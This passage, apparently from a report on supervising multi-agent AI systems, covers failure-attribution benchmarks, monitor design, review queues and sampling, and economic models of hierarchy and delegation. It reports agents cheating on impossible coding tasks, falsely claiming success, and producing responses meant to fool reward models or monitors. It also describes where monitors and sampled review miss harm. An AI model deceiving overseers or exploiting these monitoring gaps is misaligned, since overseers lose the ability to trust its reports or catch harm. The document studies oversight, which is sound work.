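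Zhang and colleagues explain that finding the agent requires an overview, while finding the step requires picking one detail out of a long text. Their results on the long runs fit this explanation, since GPT-4o came within five steps of the mistake 43.1% of the time when it read the whole log and 33.6% when it read step by step. When the model reads step by step, a single false alarm also ends the search, so it never reads the later steps.

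They also combined the two methods. GPT-4o first read the whole log to name the agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. The combination found the right step in 12.3% of the long runs, compared with 7.9% for reading step by step alone. However, it used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

All three methods did worse on longer logs, and on runs of 93 to 130 steps they almost never found the right step. This does not prove that GPT-4o read long logs badly, because a random guess is also less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from, as in the dilution example.

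Reading in pieces isn't always better, even for finding the right step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a similar dataset of 220 failed runs, called TraceElephant, and also used GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wasn't given the correct answer, it named the right step in 22.7% of runs when it read the whole record and 12.5% when it read step by step. Chen and colleagues think the prompts for later steps became too long because each included all the earlier steps.

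No method should be expected to score 100% on such datasets. When Chen and colleagues' three experts first labelled the runs independently, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

### Better readers in 2026

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on part of Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

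| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages fit a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 at finding the step in long runs is a single run. The improvement over GPT-4o is far too large to be explained by one run. Even so, a supervisor who relied on the best of these models would look at the wrong step in about three out of five long runs.

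Small models trained for the task can also do well. *StepFinder* (2026) describes one that found the right step in long runs more than three times as often as a language model reading step by step. It is designed to favour early steps, which may help on these datasets because of where the errors tend to fall, but might not help on other systems. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps, but its main test set is different, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table.

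Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations contain evidence about the failing step that the model doesn't use in its answer. They had seven small open models read each log and recorded the models' activations at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to pick out the failing step from those activations. On the short runs, Qwen 7B named the right step 14.3% of the time with the best prompt, while the probe found it 47.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

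That name slightly overstates the evidence. The probe learned from labelled examples, whereas the prompted model had none, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the labels. It could have learned what kinds of steps tend to contain the errors. A second experiment gives the name more support. Zheng and colleagues found the parts of the model that paid most attention to the failing step and connected them to the parts that produce its answer. Qwen 7B then identified the right step in 30.2% of the short runs, about twice as often as with the best prompt. They needed labelled runs to decide which parts to connect, but the model gave the answer itself, so it seems to have already contained at least some of the information it needed to answer more accurately.

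### When the agent's reasoning is in the record

Whether a monitor reads the agent's reasoning may also affect how well it judges. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with three versions of a monitor. One saw only the agent's actions, including tool results and the final answer. Another saw only the written reasoning, and a third saw everything. They used situations where they could establish the truth without the monitor. In one, they gave the agent an impossible coding task, so if its tests passed, it must have cheated.

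Each monitor's score was the share of bad behaviour it caught multiplied by the share of good behaviour it cleared. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that saw only actions got middling scores. Those that saw only the reasoning did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best. Agents that wrote more reasoning were also generally easier to monitor, so longer text helped when it contained the right evidence.

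There were exceptions. When an agent's tools failed and it claimed to have done the task anyway, monitors missed more of the lies, probably because such a lie takes little reasoning. Guan and colleagues also mention a small number of cases at OpenAI in which the agent's final response misled a monitor during training. The response seemed intended to fool the reward model, which scores a model's answers in training.

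*No One Monitor Fits All* reports a case in which reading the agents' reasoning did more harm than good. It compares five ways of monitoring, using five models as monitors, on two kinds of task. In tasks where agents could earn a high score by cheating, their reasoning sometimes misled the monitors. Blind debate, in which the judge reads only the arguments of two debating models and never sees the agent's record, did best on average. It raised GPT-4o's monitoring score by 0.31. This score is the probability that a monitor finds a randomly chosen bad run more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 did not need a debate and could read the record directly.

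The two sets of results may disagree because Guan and colleagues normally used GPT-5 as their monitor rather than GPT-4o. A strong monitor can compare an agent's excuse with what the agent did, while a weaker one may just accept the excuse. But strength isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4o-mini gained less from the other methods than stronger models did. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* finds more generally that today's monitors often detect sabotage better when they have less information.

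### Does knowing the plan help the monitor?

No published experiment appears to vary only whether a monitor knows the goal or the plan. Chen and colleagues come closest, because they removed different kinds of information from the same failed runs. Some readers received each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Some received background information: the task instruction, the list of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design. GPT-4o could choose which parts of the record to open.

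| What the record contained | Agent named correctly | Step named correctly |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and background | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and background | 66% | 30% |

More information helped here. The background alone added only two percentage points, but it added nine for agents and seven for steps when GPT-4o could also see the inputs. In the customer-table example, the plan and the export were likewise informative only when seen together.

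However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the plan. The background included much more than the goal, and it didn't necessarily list the subtasks or their order. The agents' inputs usually repeated the task instruction, so a reader without the background could often still tell what the user wanted. The difference of two percentage points is also only four or five of the 220 runs.

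Both datasets also allow a cleaner test of a different piece of information, the correct answer to the user's question (or, for coding tasks, whether the tests passed). Adding it raised the share of correctly named steps from 26.1% to 30.3% in TraceElephant, and from 15.3% to 25.5% when the short runs in Who&When were read step by step. One relevant fact can therefore help a reader who already has the whole record, but a supervisor seldom knows the right answer while the agents are still working.

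Including the goal in the record is also different from asking the monitor to think about it, which made little difference in one test. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) describes a long prompt for grading the seriousness of misconduct in agents' runs from 1 to 10. One section told the grader to work out first what the user had asked for and what kind of environment the agent was in. Apollo Research removed that section and graded 1,094 runs with three models. The average error had been about one point, and it changed by less than 0.02. Even grades for unauthorised deletions, which depend on what the user permitted, got no worse. By contrast, the average error rose by a quarter of a point when Apollo Research stopped the graders from writing out their reasoning.

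The graders could still read the user's request in the record, so the result suggests only that they didn't need a reminder of it, not that the request was irrelevant. The result may also be somewhat circular, because the grades that Apollo Research treated as correct came from an ensemble of models, not from people.

Jia and colleagues found that judges caught many more errors when asked more specific questions. Experts had marked 281 errors in records of research agents. A single general judge found at most 154 of them (54.8%), even with a description of the system's design. A set of judges that each looked for one kind of problem, such as a poor plan or a departure from the plan, found 267 (95.0%). The specialised judges also had worked examples and, as a group, more chances to notice an error. The percentages don't reflect false alarms. Still, the general judge seems to have missed many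 detectable errors.

One coding agent that Jia and colleagues studied never wrote its plan into the record, so they had to leave out the judges that dealt with plans.

### Extracting passages before judging

If long records are hard to judge, a monitor could read only the parts that matter. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* proposes extract-and-evaluate, in which one monitor selects the relevant excerpts from an agent's record and a second scores them. The second monitor has less to read and sees less of the agent's self-justification.

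The second monitor can't recover anything that the first one leaves out. Suppose the extractor keeps the decisive passage with probability r. The judge then recognises the problem with probability j_short if the passage is among the excerpts, compared with j_long if it reads the full record. Extraction helps only if

r × j_short > j_long.

If the judge would recognise 80% of problems in excerpts and 50% in full records, the extractor has to keep more than 62.5% of the decisive passages for excerpts to catch more problems. That may be difficult. When GPT-4o tried to locate the mistake in the long runs in Who&When, an excerpt covering five steps either side of its best guess would have included the mistake only 43% of the time. An extractor can keep more passages, but the judge then has more to read, and j_short moves closer to j_long.

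Extraction is riskiest when a passage is relevant only because of the plan. In the customer-table example, an extractor without the plan could not tell the unplanned exports from the planned ones. It could drop all the exports as routine, so that even a judge with the plan would never see them, or it could keep all 20,396 and save the judge little work. It could not extract the 160 cases in which a misbehaving subagent failed to make a planned export, because there would be no passage to extract. The extractor therefore needs the plan at least as much as the judge does. Giving it the plan should usually be practical, since a list of subtasks is short compared with the transcripts.

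Even with the plan, an extractor may drop a passage whose importance becomes clear only later, especially if it reads the record in order. In the Magentic-One runs that Chen and colleagues studied, GPT-4o identified the step with the mistake in 8% of cases when that step was in the first third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last. They suggest that a badly divided task or a false assumption can look reasonable until later steps fail because of it.

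It is safer to let the judge choose what to read and go back for more. In TraceElephant, GPT-4o could list the outputs of every step and then inspect the input and output of any step it chose. With the correct answer available, it named the right step in 30.3% of runs, compared with 28.1% when it read everything at once. The gain is small, but the judge can still read anything it skipped. Chen and colleagues raised the figure to 33.3% by also rerunning the system from a suspected step with the mistake corrected and checking whether the next three steps improved.

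## When does a central monitor become a bottleneck?

A judge takes longer on each case if it goes back to the record for more evidence or reruns a doubtful step. The extra time may not matter when it is reviewing a single failed run afterward, but when it is monitoring dozens of agents at once, time spent on one delays its verdicts on the others.

### A queue of reviews

Suppose a monitor can clear 60 reviews a minute on average, and each agent sends it two actions a minute. It looks as if the monitor could serve 30 agents. But actions arrive at random moments and some take longer to review than others, so a queue forms well before that point. In the standard model, arrivals are independent of one another and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average time an action spends with the monitor, including the review itself, is then

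W = 1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of reviews the monitor can clear per minute and λ is the number that arrive.

| Agents | Actions arriving per minute | Share of time the monitor is busy | Average time per action |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | 1.5 seconds |
| 20 | 40 | 67% | 3 seconds |
| 25 | 50 | 83% | 6 seconds |
| 28 | 56 | 93% | 15 seconds |
| 29 | 58 | 97% | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

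Going from 20 agents to 28 adds 40% to the monitor's work and makes the average delay five times as long. With 28 agents, about one action in 20 takes more than 45 seconds.

The effect of an overload depends on whether the agents wait for the monitor to approve each action. If they carry on working, 35 agents send ten more actions a minute than the monitor can clear. After an hour, 600 actions are waiting and the monitor is ten minutes behind. An agent that does something harmful then will take about 20 more actions before the monitor sees the harmful one. If the agents wait, the backlog can't keep growing, but they slow down. Sixty agents would each complete about one action a minute instead of two, so the last 30 would add almost nothing to the total.

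Extra context also reduces the number of reviews a monitor can handle. If reading the plan lengthens the average review from 1 second to 1.5, the monitor can complete only 40 reviews a minute, and 20 agents are enough to overload it. Reading whole trajectories can take far more time. A monitor that rereads a run from the beginning after every step reads 5,050 steps over a 100-step run, although a system that can reuse its earlier reading avoids much of this work.

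Unlike a human inspector, an AI monitor is easy to copy. Two monitors sharing one queue would cut the average delay for 28 agents from 15 seconds to about 1.3 seconds. However, each would see only about half of the actions, so one might approve the notch in the joist while the other approved the hole, and neither would see both.

### Reviewing a sample

A monitor that reviews a random 10% of actions could serve 200 agents with an average delay of 3 seconds. How much harm it misses depends on how many steps it must review to detect the harm. The table compares two sampling methods, which involve about the same amount of reading, on a harmful sequence of five steps.

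| Steps the monitor must see | Random 10% of steps | Random 10% of whole trajectories |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Any one | 41% | 10% |
| Any two | 8.1% | 10% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

The 41% is 1 − 0.9⁵ and the 0.001% is 0.1⁵. Sampling steps works much better than sampling whole trajectories if a single step reveals the harm, such as sending a phishing email. The two methods are about equal if the monitor needs to see any two steps. If the harm is visible only when all five steps are seen together, sampling steps almost never catches it, so the monitor has to sample whole trajectories.

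The subtasks in DecompBench would mostly belong in the lower rows, since guard models labelled about 97% of them as benign. When a task is split up this way, even one agent's whole trajectory can be too small a unit to sample. If an orchestrator gives the five steps to five subagents, a random 10% sample of subagent trajectories will include all five only 0.001% of the time. In that case, the supervisor has to sample complete tasks, including the records of the orchestrator and all its subagents.

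Even so, a 10% sample of tasks misses nine out of ten isolated incidents, so it is a poor safeguard against a single irreversible action. It works better against faults that recur. If the same fault appears in 22 tasks, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how small a sample can be when reviewers also correct the errors they find. Suppose an agent's work is right with probability σ, reviewers check a fraction k of it, and they catch and correct a fraction c of the errors they come across. The share of finished work that is right is then σ + (1 − σ)ck. To reach a target p, the reviewers must check at least

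k = (p − σ) / ((1 − σ)c).

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the work they check. To reach the target of 80%, they have to check 85% of the work. Checking a 10% sample would raise quality only from 55% to 58%. Sampling saves more effort when the agent is more accurate. By the same formula, an agent that is right 75% of the time needs only 31% of its work checked, while one that is right less than about 43% of the time will miss the target even if reviewers check everything.

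### Adding layers

An orchestrator with too many subagents to watch can hand groups of subtasks to other orchestrators, each with its own subagents, much as a builder hires foremen. This shortens the top orchestrator's queue, but instructions and reports pass through more agents.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that this is what ultimately limits the size of firms. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out his model. Control, α, is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If α is the same at every level and nothing repairs the losses, an organisation with n levels keeps

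A = αⁿ⁻¹

of the top manager's intentions. With α = 0.9 and four levels, there are three handovers and 73% survives. If each manager supervises ten people, 1,000 workers at the bottom do the useful work of 729. Adding a fifth level gives 10,000 workers who do the useful work of 6,561. Total output still rises, but each worker contributes less and costs as much as before, so at some point another level is no longer worth its cost.

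Williamson expected this loss for two reasons. First, messages change when people repeat them. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Second, a chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Both kinds of loss occur even if everyone in the organisation wants the same thing.

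More layers can be better, because a manager with fewer subordinates can give each one more attention. Managers with ten subordinates each can reach 100 workers in two handovers, while managers with five each need three. If each handover in the wider arrangement preserves 90% of control, 81% remains after two. The narrower arrangement does better only if each of its three handovers preserves more than about 93%.

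Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that whether loss of control limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works. If employees can't tell when someone is checking them, the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size. The firm can pay employees enough that shirking isn't worth the risk of being caught, so people at every level work properly and no loss of control accumulates. If employees know when a check is coming, loss of control may limit the firm's size.

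van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this reply, saying that it needs bold extra assumptions and that Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, refuted it mathematically. Whoever is right about the mathematics, the reply is about effort. Pay and surprise checks can stop a foreman from shirking, but they can't stop him from misunderstanding an instruction, and misunderstanding is the more relevant problem for subagents, which earn no wages.

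AI systems can avoid some of the loss that Williamson described. An orchestrator can copy the user's request word for word into every assignment, which a chain of human messengers could not do reliably. A subagent that can read the original request can also correct distortions introduced higher up, whereas Williamson assumed that such losses are never recovered. Reports sent upwards are harder to protect. If every level forwarded everything it received, the top orchestrator would have as much to read as it would without the layers, so each level has to summarise. Anthropic's toolkit allows subagents three layers deep by default, so a finding at the bottom may be summarised three times.

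van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also extend the model over time. In their simulation, control eventually falls so low that the superior no longer has the information needed to diagnose the problem, and from then on can't repair it. They conclude that every organisation reaches this point sooner or later. A simulation can't establish anything so general, but the mechanism is plausible for an orchestrator that receives only summaries, because it would also have to rely on summaries to find out that the summaries had become unreliable.

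### Passing on only the hard cases

A supervisor can also leave routine cases to others. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes production workers who learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem, because the worker can try it first and ask for help if he fails.

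One expert can help many workers if they pass on only the problems they can't solve. If each worker meets ten problems an hour and passes on 10% of them, and the expert needs three minutes for each, the expert can serve at most 20 workers. If the workers learn to solve 95% of problems themselves, that limit rises to 40 without the expert working any faster. The practical limit is somewhat lower in both cases, because queues grow long even before the expert is fully busy.

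Some evidence comes from law firms, where associates handle routine work and partners deal with the harder questions. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* uses 1992 census data on thousands of US law offices and finds patterns consistent with a model of this type. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimate that hierarchy raises the output of US legal services by at least 30%. That estimate depends on their model being right, because they used it to infer what lawyers would have produced without hierarchies.

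Other economists have treated reading as the scarce resource. Roy Radner studied how to add up a long list of numbers when each person can take in only one number at a time. If each number takes a minute, one person needs 64 minutes to add 64 numbers. Eight people can each add eight numbers in eight minutes, then combine their totals in pairs over three more one-minute rounds, finishing in 11 minutes. Each extra person helps less, and even 64 people need seven minutes because they still have to combine their totals. In Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's model, people also get faster at handling one type of information with practice, but they spend more time communicating the more finely they specialise.

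Addition suits a hierarchy unusually well because a subtotal contains everything the next person needs to know about the numbers below it. In Holmström's terms, the subtotal is a sufficient statistic. A summary of a subagent's work seldom contains everything its supervisor needs to know. For example, a foreman who reports "all cuts within limits" leaves out where the cuts are, which the builder needs to know about the joist.

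Escalation also depends on recognising which cases are hard. Garicano's worker knows when he hasn't solved a problem, but the command-line agents that checked their own work noticed only 61% of their incorrect solutions on average. If agents like these decide what to escalate, even a perfect supervisor won't see the other 39%.

A monitor that knows the plan can make better choices about what to pass on. In the customer-table example, the plan cut the number of exports to investigate from 20,396 to 556, which still included most of the misbehaving subagents' exports. Although the plan added to the work of each review in the queue example, looking up one line of it here reduces the investigators' work from about 1,700 hours to 46, at five minutes per export.

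### How many agents should one supervisor have?

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, has a formal model of team size. A designer runs n agents and can measure only their combined output,

y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + ε,

where eᵢ is agent i's effort and ε is measurement error. The variance of the error is G(n)σ², and Ray assumes that G grows faster than in proportion to the number of agents. Each agent's reward is a fixed amount plus a bonus b for every unit of measured output. The agents dislike risk. (Ray suggests that an AI agent might behave this way because a very low reward could exhaust its computing budget.)

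Adding an agent makes the measurement noisier for everyone. Bonuses then depend more on luck, and the designer does best to reduce them:

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²).

Here q is the value of a unit of output, r is how much the agents dislike risk, and c is how costly they find effort. An extra agent therefore adds its own work but weakens the incentives of all the others. The best team size is the n that satisfies

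nG′(n) − G(n) = 1/(rcσ²).

For example, if G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 0.01, the best team has ten agents. If the noise variance is four times as large, the best team has five. The bonus is half of q in both cases. Ray's main result is that, whenever G is a power of n such as n², the designer should respond to noisier measurement with a smaller team and the same bonus.

Ray then adds a supervisory agent, which can reduce the noise by spending resources on monitoring. A more efficient supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile. With G(n) = n², halving the supervisor's cost of monitoring doubles the best team size. But the supervisor also dislikes risk and needs its own bonus, so in this case the designer should add a supervisor only if that more than doubles the best team size. If the team size is fixed, a supervisor is most useful when measurement is moderately noisy. When measurement is already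 good, a simple automatic check is enough, and when it is very bad, the supervisor's bonus becomes too expensive.

Ray assumes, without testing it, that G(n) grows faster than n, and the best team size depends on that assumption. If each agent contributed its own independent measurement error, G(n) would be proportional to n, the equation would have no solution, and every extra agent would help at least a little. Faster growth is plausible when agents interfere with one another, but it needs evidence. In this model, noise does harm only by making bonuses riskier. An orchestrator pays no bonuses, so it can't use the formula to decide how many subagents to run. The more general point, that a supervisor who measures better can manage more agents, doesn't depend on bonuses and probably does apply to orchestrators.

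### Where to put a limited number of checks

Azevedo advises checking early. Suppose one agent writes code, another reviews it, and the result goes to three parallel branches that check tests, requirements and security before a final decision on whether to merge it. An error the reviewer misses reaches all three branches. In Azevedo's simulation, removing correction at the reviewer lowered quality in the three branches by a total of 0.087, on a scale from 0 to 1.

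An early fault can also be hard to see in average results. If two branches depend on the same source and later rejoin, average quality at the end looks almost normal, but quality falls by 29% when the source fails. Reviewers added at the end would have to repair the same mistake in several places. To find the source, a supervisor needs to know the order of the subtasks and their dependencies, which the global plan shows.

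Limited review capacity lowered quality by 0.106 in Azevedo's simulations, more than any other problem tried. Adversarial drift in the agents' performance lowered it by 0.035, and correlated errors by 0.008. The ranking depends on how severe Azevedo made each simulated problem, so it doesn't show that limited capacity is the biggest problem in practice.

A busy reviewer can also make the agents look better than they are, which Azevedo calls masking. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and the reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the 90% may decide that the agent no longer needs much review, even though only 67% of the work would be right without it. In the simulations, a policy based on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. Azevedo recommends recording the quality of the work both before and after correction.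 That becomes harder when reviewers fall behind, because information about the agents' performance also arrives late.

None of these results come from a system in use. Azevedo's simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory, so agreement between the two mainly confirms the algebra. In the simulator, agents never adapt to the reviewer, and each piece of work is either right or wrong. The main experiments also don't compare the method with strong alternatives, such as the rules of thumb that software testers use. The case for checking early is still fairly strong because it depends only on errors spreading to later steps.

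### An orchestrator with too much in its context

Whatever an orchestrator reads usually stays in its context, so unlike a queue, the context doesn't empty once the monitor catches up. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), by a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how this caused problems in one session with Claude Code.

Garg had four subagents working on the same codebase. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5½ minutes, so running them in parallel saved roughly half the time. While they worked, the orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool it used fetched a subagent's entire transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output, and a second status check did the same. All of this text then stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn. If the transcripts came to 60,000 tokens and the session lasted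 another 50 turns, the model would have processed three million extra tokens, and the irrelevant text could have distracted it.

Garg also found that two subagents had each had to learn the same part of the codebase, which suggested that their tasks should not have been split. While other subagents were writing to the repository, another had run a command that temporarily sets aside uncommitted changes across all of it, though nothing broke. That command would have been harmless in a session with one agent, so a monitor that saw only this subagent would have had little reason to flag it.

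He responded with a few standing rules. The orchestrator should normally start two to four subagents at a time and consider merging tasks before starting five or more. It should not fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question about progress. Subagents working at the same time should not run commands that affect the whole repository.

Garg cautions that the claim that the status checks used more tokens than the duplicated work was the orchestrator's assessment of its own mistake, and he had no token counts to test it. He also says that the limit of two to four suited his own work with Claude Sonnet 5 and is not a general constant. One session can't establish how many subagents an orchestrator can manage, but it shows that an orchestrator can overload itself by trying to supervise more closely. A separate monitor could have read the same transcripts and returned a one-line answer, adding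 almost nothing to the orchestrator's context.

### What people can still review

Human reviewers reach their limit much sooner. Someone who needs ten seconds to review an action can review six a minute. Three agents taking two actions a minute each would fill that capacity, and the queue would already be growing. Running 20 subagents at once, Anthropic's default limit, would require at least seven reviewers. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on its hacking benchmark in July 2026. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would produce 20,000 actions a minute, which would take more than 3,300 people working at once to review.

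Approving an action every ten seconds also leaves a person too little time for the oversight regulators expect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's outputs, guard against relying on it too much, and intervene or override it.

Adding approval requests can weaken oversight. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review requests less well when the requests are very frequent or time is short. Garg considered making the orchestrator ask for approval each time before starting subagents, but dropped the idea because he expected to approve the requests without thinking. He kept the requirement only for large batches and for cases where it was unclear which subagent was responsible for a file.

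*Agent-Native Applications* similarly proposes keeping human review for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, and for cases where the agent is unsure what the user wants. Subagents send their questions to the orchestrator, which decides whether a person needs to see them. At the scale of OpenAI's benchmark, if orchestrators escalated one action in 1,000, the 10,000 agents would produce 20 cases a minute. At five minutes per case, reviewing them would occupy 100 people. For one person to keep up, the orchestrators and monitors would have to settle more than 99,999 out of every 100,000 actions themselves.

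Reviewing the system at intervals takes less time than approving its actions. Azevedo estimates how long agents can run before quality drifts below the target. In a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items, the best achievable quality was 0.86 and the target was 0.75, a margin of 0.11. Complexity used up 0.046 of that margin, leaving 0.064, and quality drifted down by 0.012 per period. People would therefore have to step in about every five periods, though the formula overestimated these times by about 20% in the simulations. Such a schedule can deal with gradual decline, but a single disastrous action could happen before the first review.

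If people see only the cases an orchestrator escalates, they can't tell what it has failed to escalate. They can check by reading a random sample of the tasks it didn't escalate. If they read 300 and find no serious fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unescalated tasks contain one they would recognise. At five minutes per task, this takes 25 hours, whether the agents have completed 10,000 tasks or a million. But with a million tasks, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 tasks with serious faults.

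## What if the subagent knows more than its supervisor?

Even a supervisor with time to review every action may lack facts that the subagent has. Suppose the builder's drawings show a cable running up the left side of a window. The electrician opens the wall, finds a gas pipe there and runs the cable up the right side. An inspector who compares the wiring with the drawings will find that it departs from the plan, although the electrician was right to move the cable.

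### Facts that never reach the planner

The classic account of this problem is about whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge can use it only while the opportunity lasts, and only if they have a say in the decision.

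Hayek thought statistics could not convey such knowledge to a central planner. They lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. A subagent's summary can lose such details too.

He also argued that change makes planning harder, since a detailed plan would be much easier to draw up if people could follow it for years without making another important decision. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator's plan should be most reliable when little changes during the work, as in renaming files, and least reliable when early findings determine what to do next.

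But to decide well, Hayek's "man on the spot" needs to know both the local facts and how his decision fits in with everyone else's. In a market, prices supply much of the latter. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, without having to know why. Subagents normally have no prices, so the orchestrator has to tell each one about relevant changes elsewhere. The operators in OS-Blind could see the screen but not the user's instruction, so they had the local facts without the wider context.

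Hayek gives no measurements to support his argument, and part of it applies less well to AI agents. A shipper can't write down everything he knows about his trade, but most of what a subagent learns during a task arrives as text or images that the system could forward in full. The supervisor would then need time to read it all, or would have to rely on a shorter report that may be unreliable.

### Reports from an agent with different preferences

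A report may be unreliable even if the agent knows the facts exactly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed an informed agent who sends a message to a principal. The principal then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk if the agent gives up nothing by sending them and the principal can't verify them.

In the standard example, the relevant fact m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent observes it. The principal wants the decision to equal m, while the agent wants m + 0.1. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the one they wanted.

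Suppose the agent reports an exact number and the principal believes him. If m is 0.4, he will report 0.5 to get the decision he wants. If she expects this and subtracts 0.1, he will report 0.6, and so on, so she can't take any exact report at face value. But a vaguer report can be credible. Suppose he says only whether m is below or above 0.3, and she chooses the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When m is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. He prefers 0.15 when m is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

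The principal's average loss depends on who decides and with what information:

- If she decides uninformed, she chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083.
- If she decides on his report, she loses (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.
- If she lets him decide, he always chooses 0.1 too high and she loses 0.1², or 0.010.

So she does best to let him decide, even though she knows he will get it slightly wrong. More generally, if their preferences differ by b and the agent can make N distinct reports, her loss when she decides on his report is

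1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

where N is at most the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table shows what happens as b grows. In the last column, the agent decides but can't choose anything above 1 − b, which is the best limit for the principal to set.

| Difference in preferences (b) | Distinct reports | Principal decides on report | Agent decides | Agent decides, up to a limit |
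| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Once the difference reaches 0.25, only one report is possible. It contains no information, so the principal gains nothing by asking. Letting the agent decide without a limit is still better than deciding uninformed until the difference reaches about 0.289, or 0.5 with the limit.

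The table assumes that the two settle on the most informative reports possible. Sobel and Crawford show that, under certain assumptions, both would prefer this before the agent learns the fact. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof of one of their theorems and corrected it, but the theorem itself stands.)

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared reporting with delegation more generally and found that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. If m could be anywhere between 0 and 10 and the difference in preferences were still 0.1, her expected loss would be about 8.3 if she decided without the agent's information, but still only 0.010 if she let the agent decide.

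Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A monitor that can only approve or block an AI subagent's actions has such a veto. An agent facing a veto has a reason to propose whatever will pass, even if the facts support a different action. The limit in the table works differently because the principal sets it before the agent learns anything, so it is more like restricting a subagent's tools than requiring it to request approval.

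Deimen and Szalay (2016) reach the opposite conclusion about delegation when the expert also chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision himself investigates only what matters to him. If he has to report to the decision-maker instead, he also investigates what matters to her, so she is better off making the decision herself.

Whether a supervisor should delegate to a subagent depends largely on why its reports might mislead. Cheap talk is vague because the agent would exploit a precise report. If a subagent preferred a choice 0.1 too high but honestly reported m, the supervisor could simply choose m and lose nothing, so she should not delegate. She can also verify many of a subagent's claims in the logs. The case for delegation is strongest when she can rely on neither honest reports nor logs, such as when a subagent has been trained to favour finishing the task and its report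 is a judgement that no log can confirm.

### Local decisions that have to fit together

The gas pipe affected only the electrician's work. But if he moves the cable to a joist that the plumber also needs, the two decisions have to fit together, and a central decision-maker is more useful.

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When does coordination require centralization?*, studied this problem in a firm with two divisions. Each division's manager privately knows the local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂. Alonso and colleagues write the divisions' profits as

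π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²
π₂ = K₂ − (d₂ − θ₂)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

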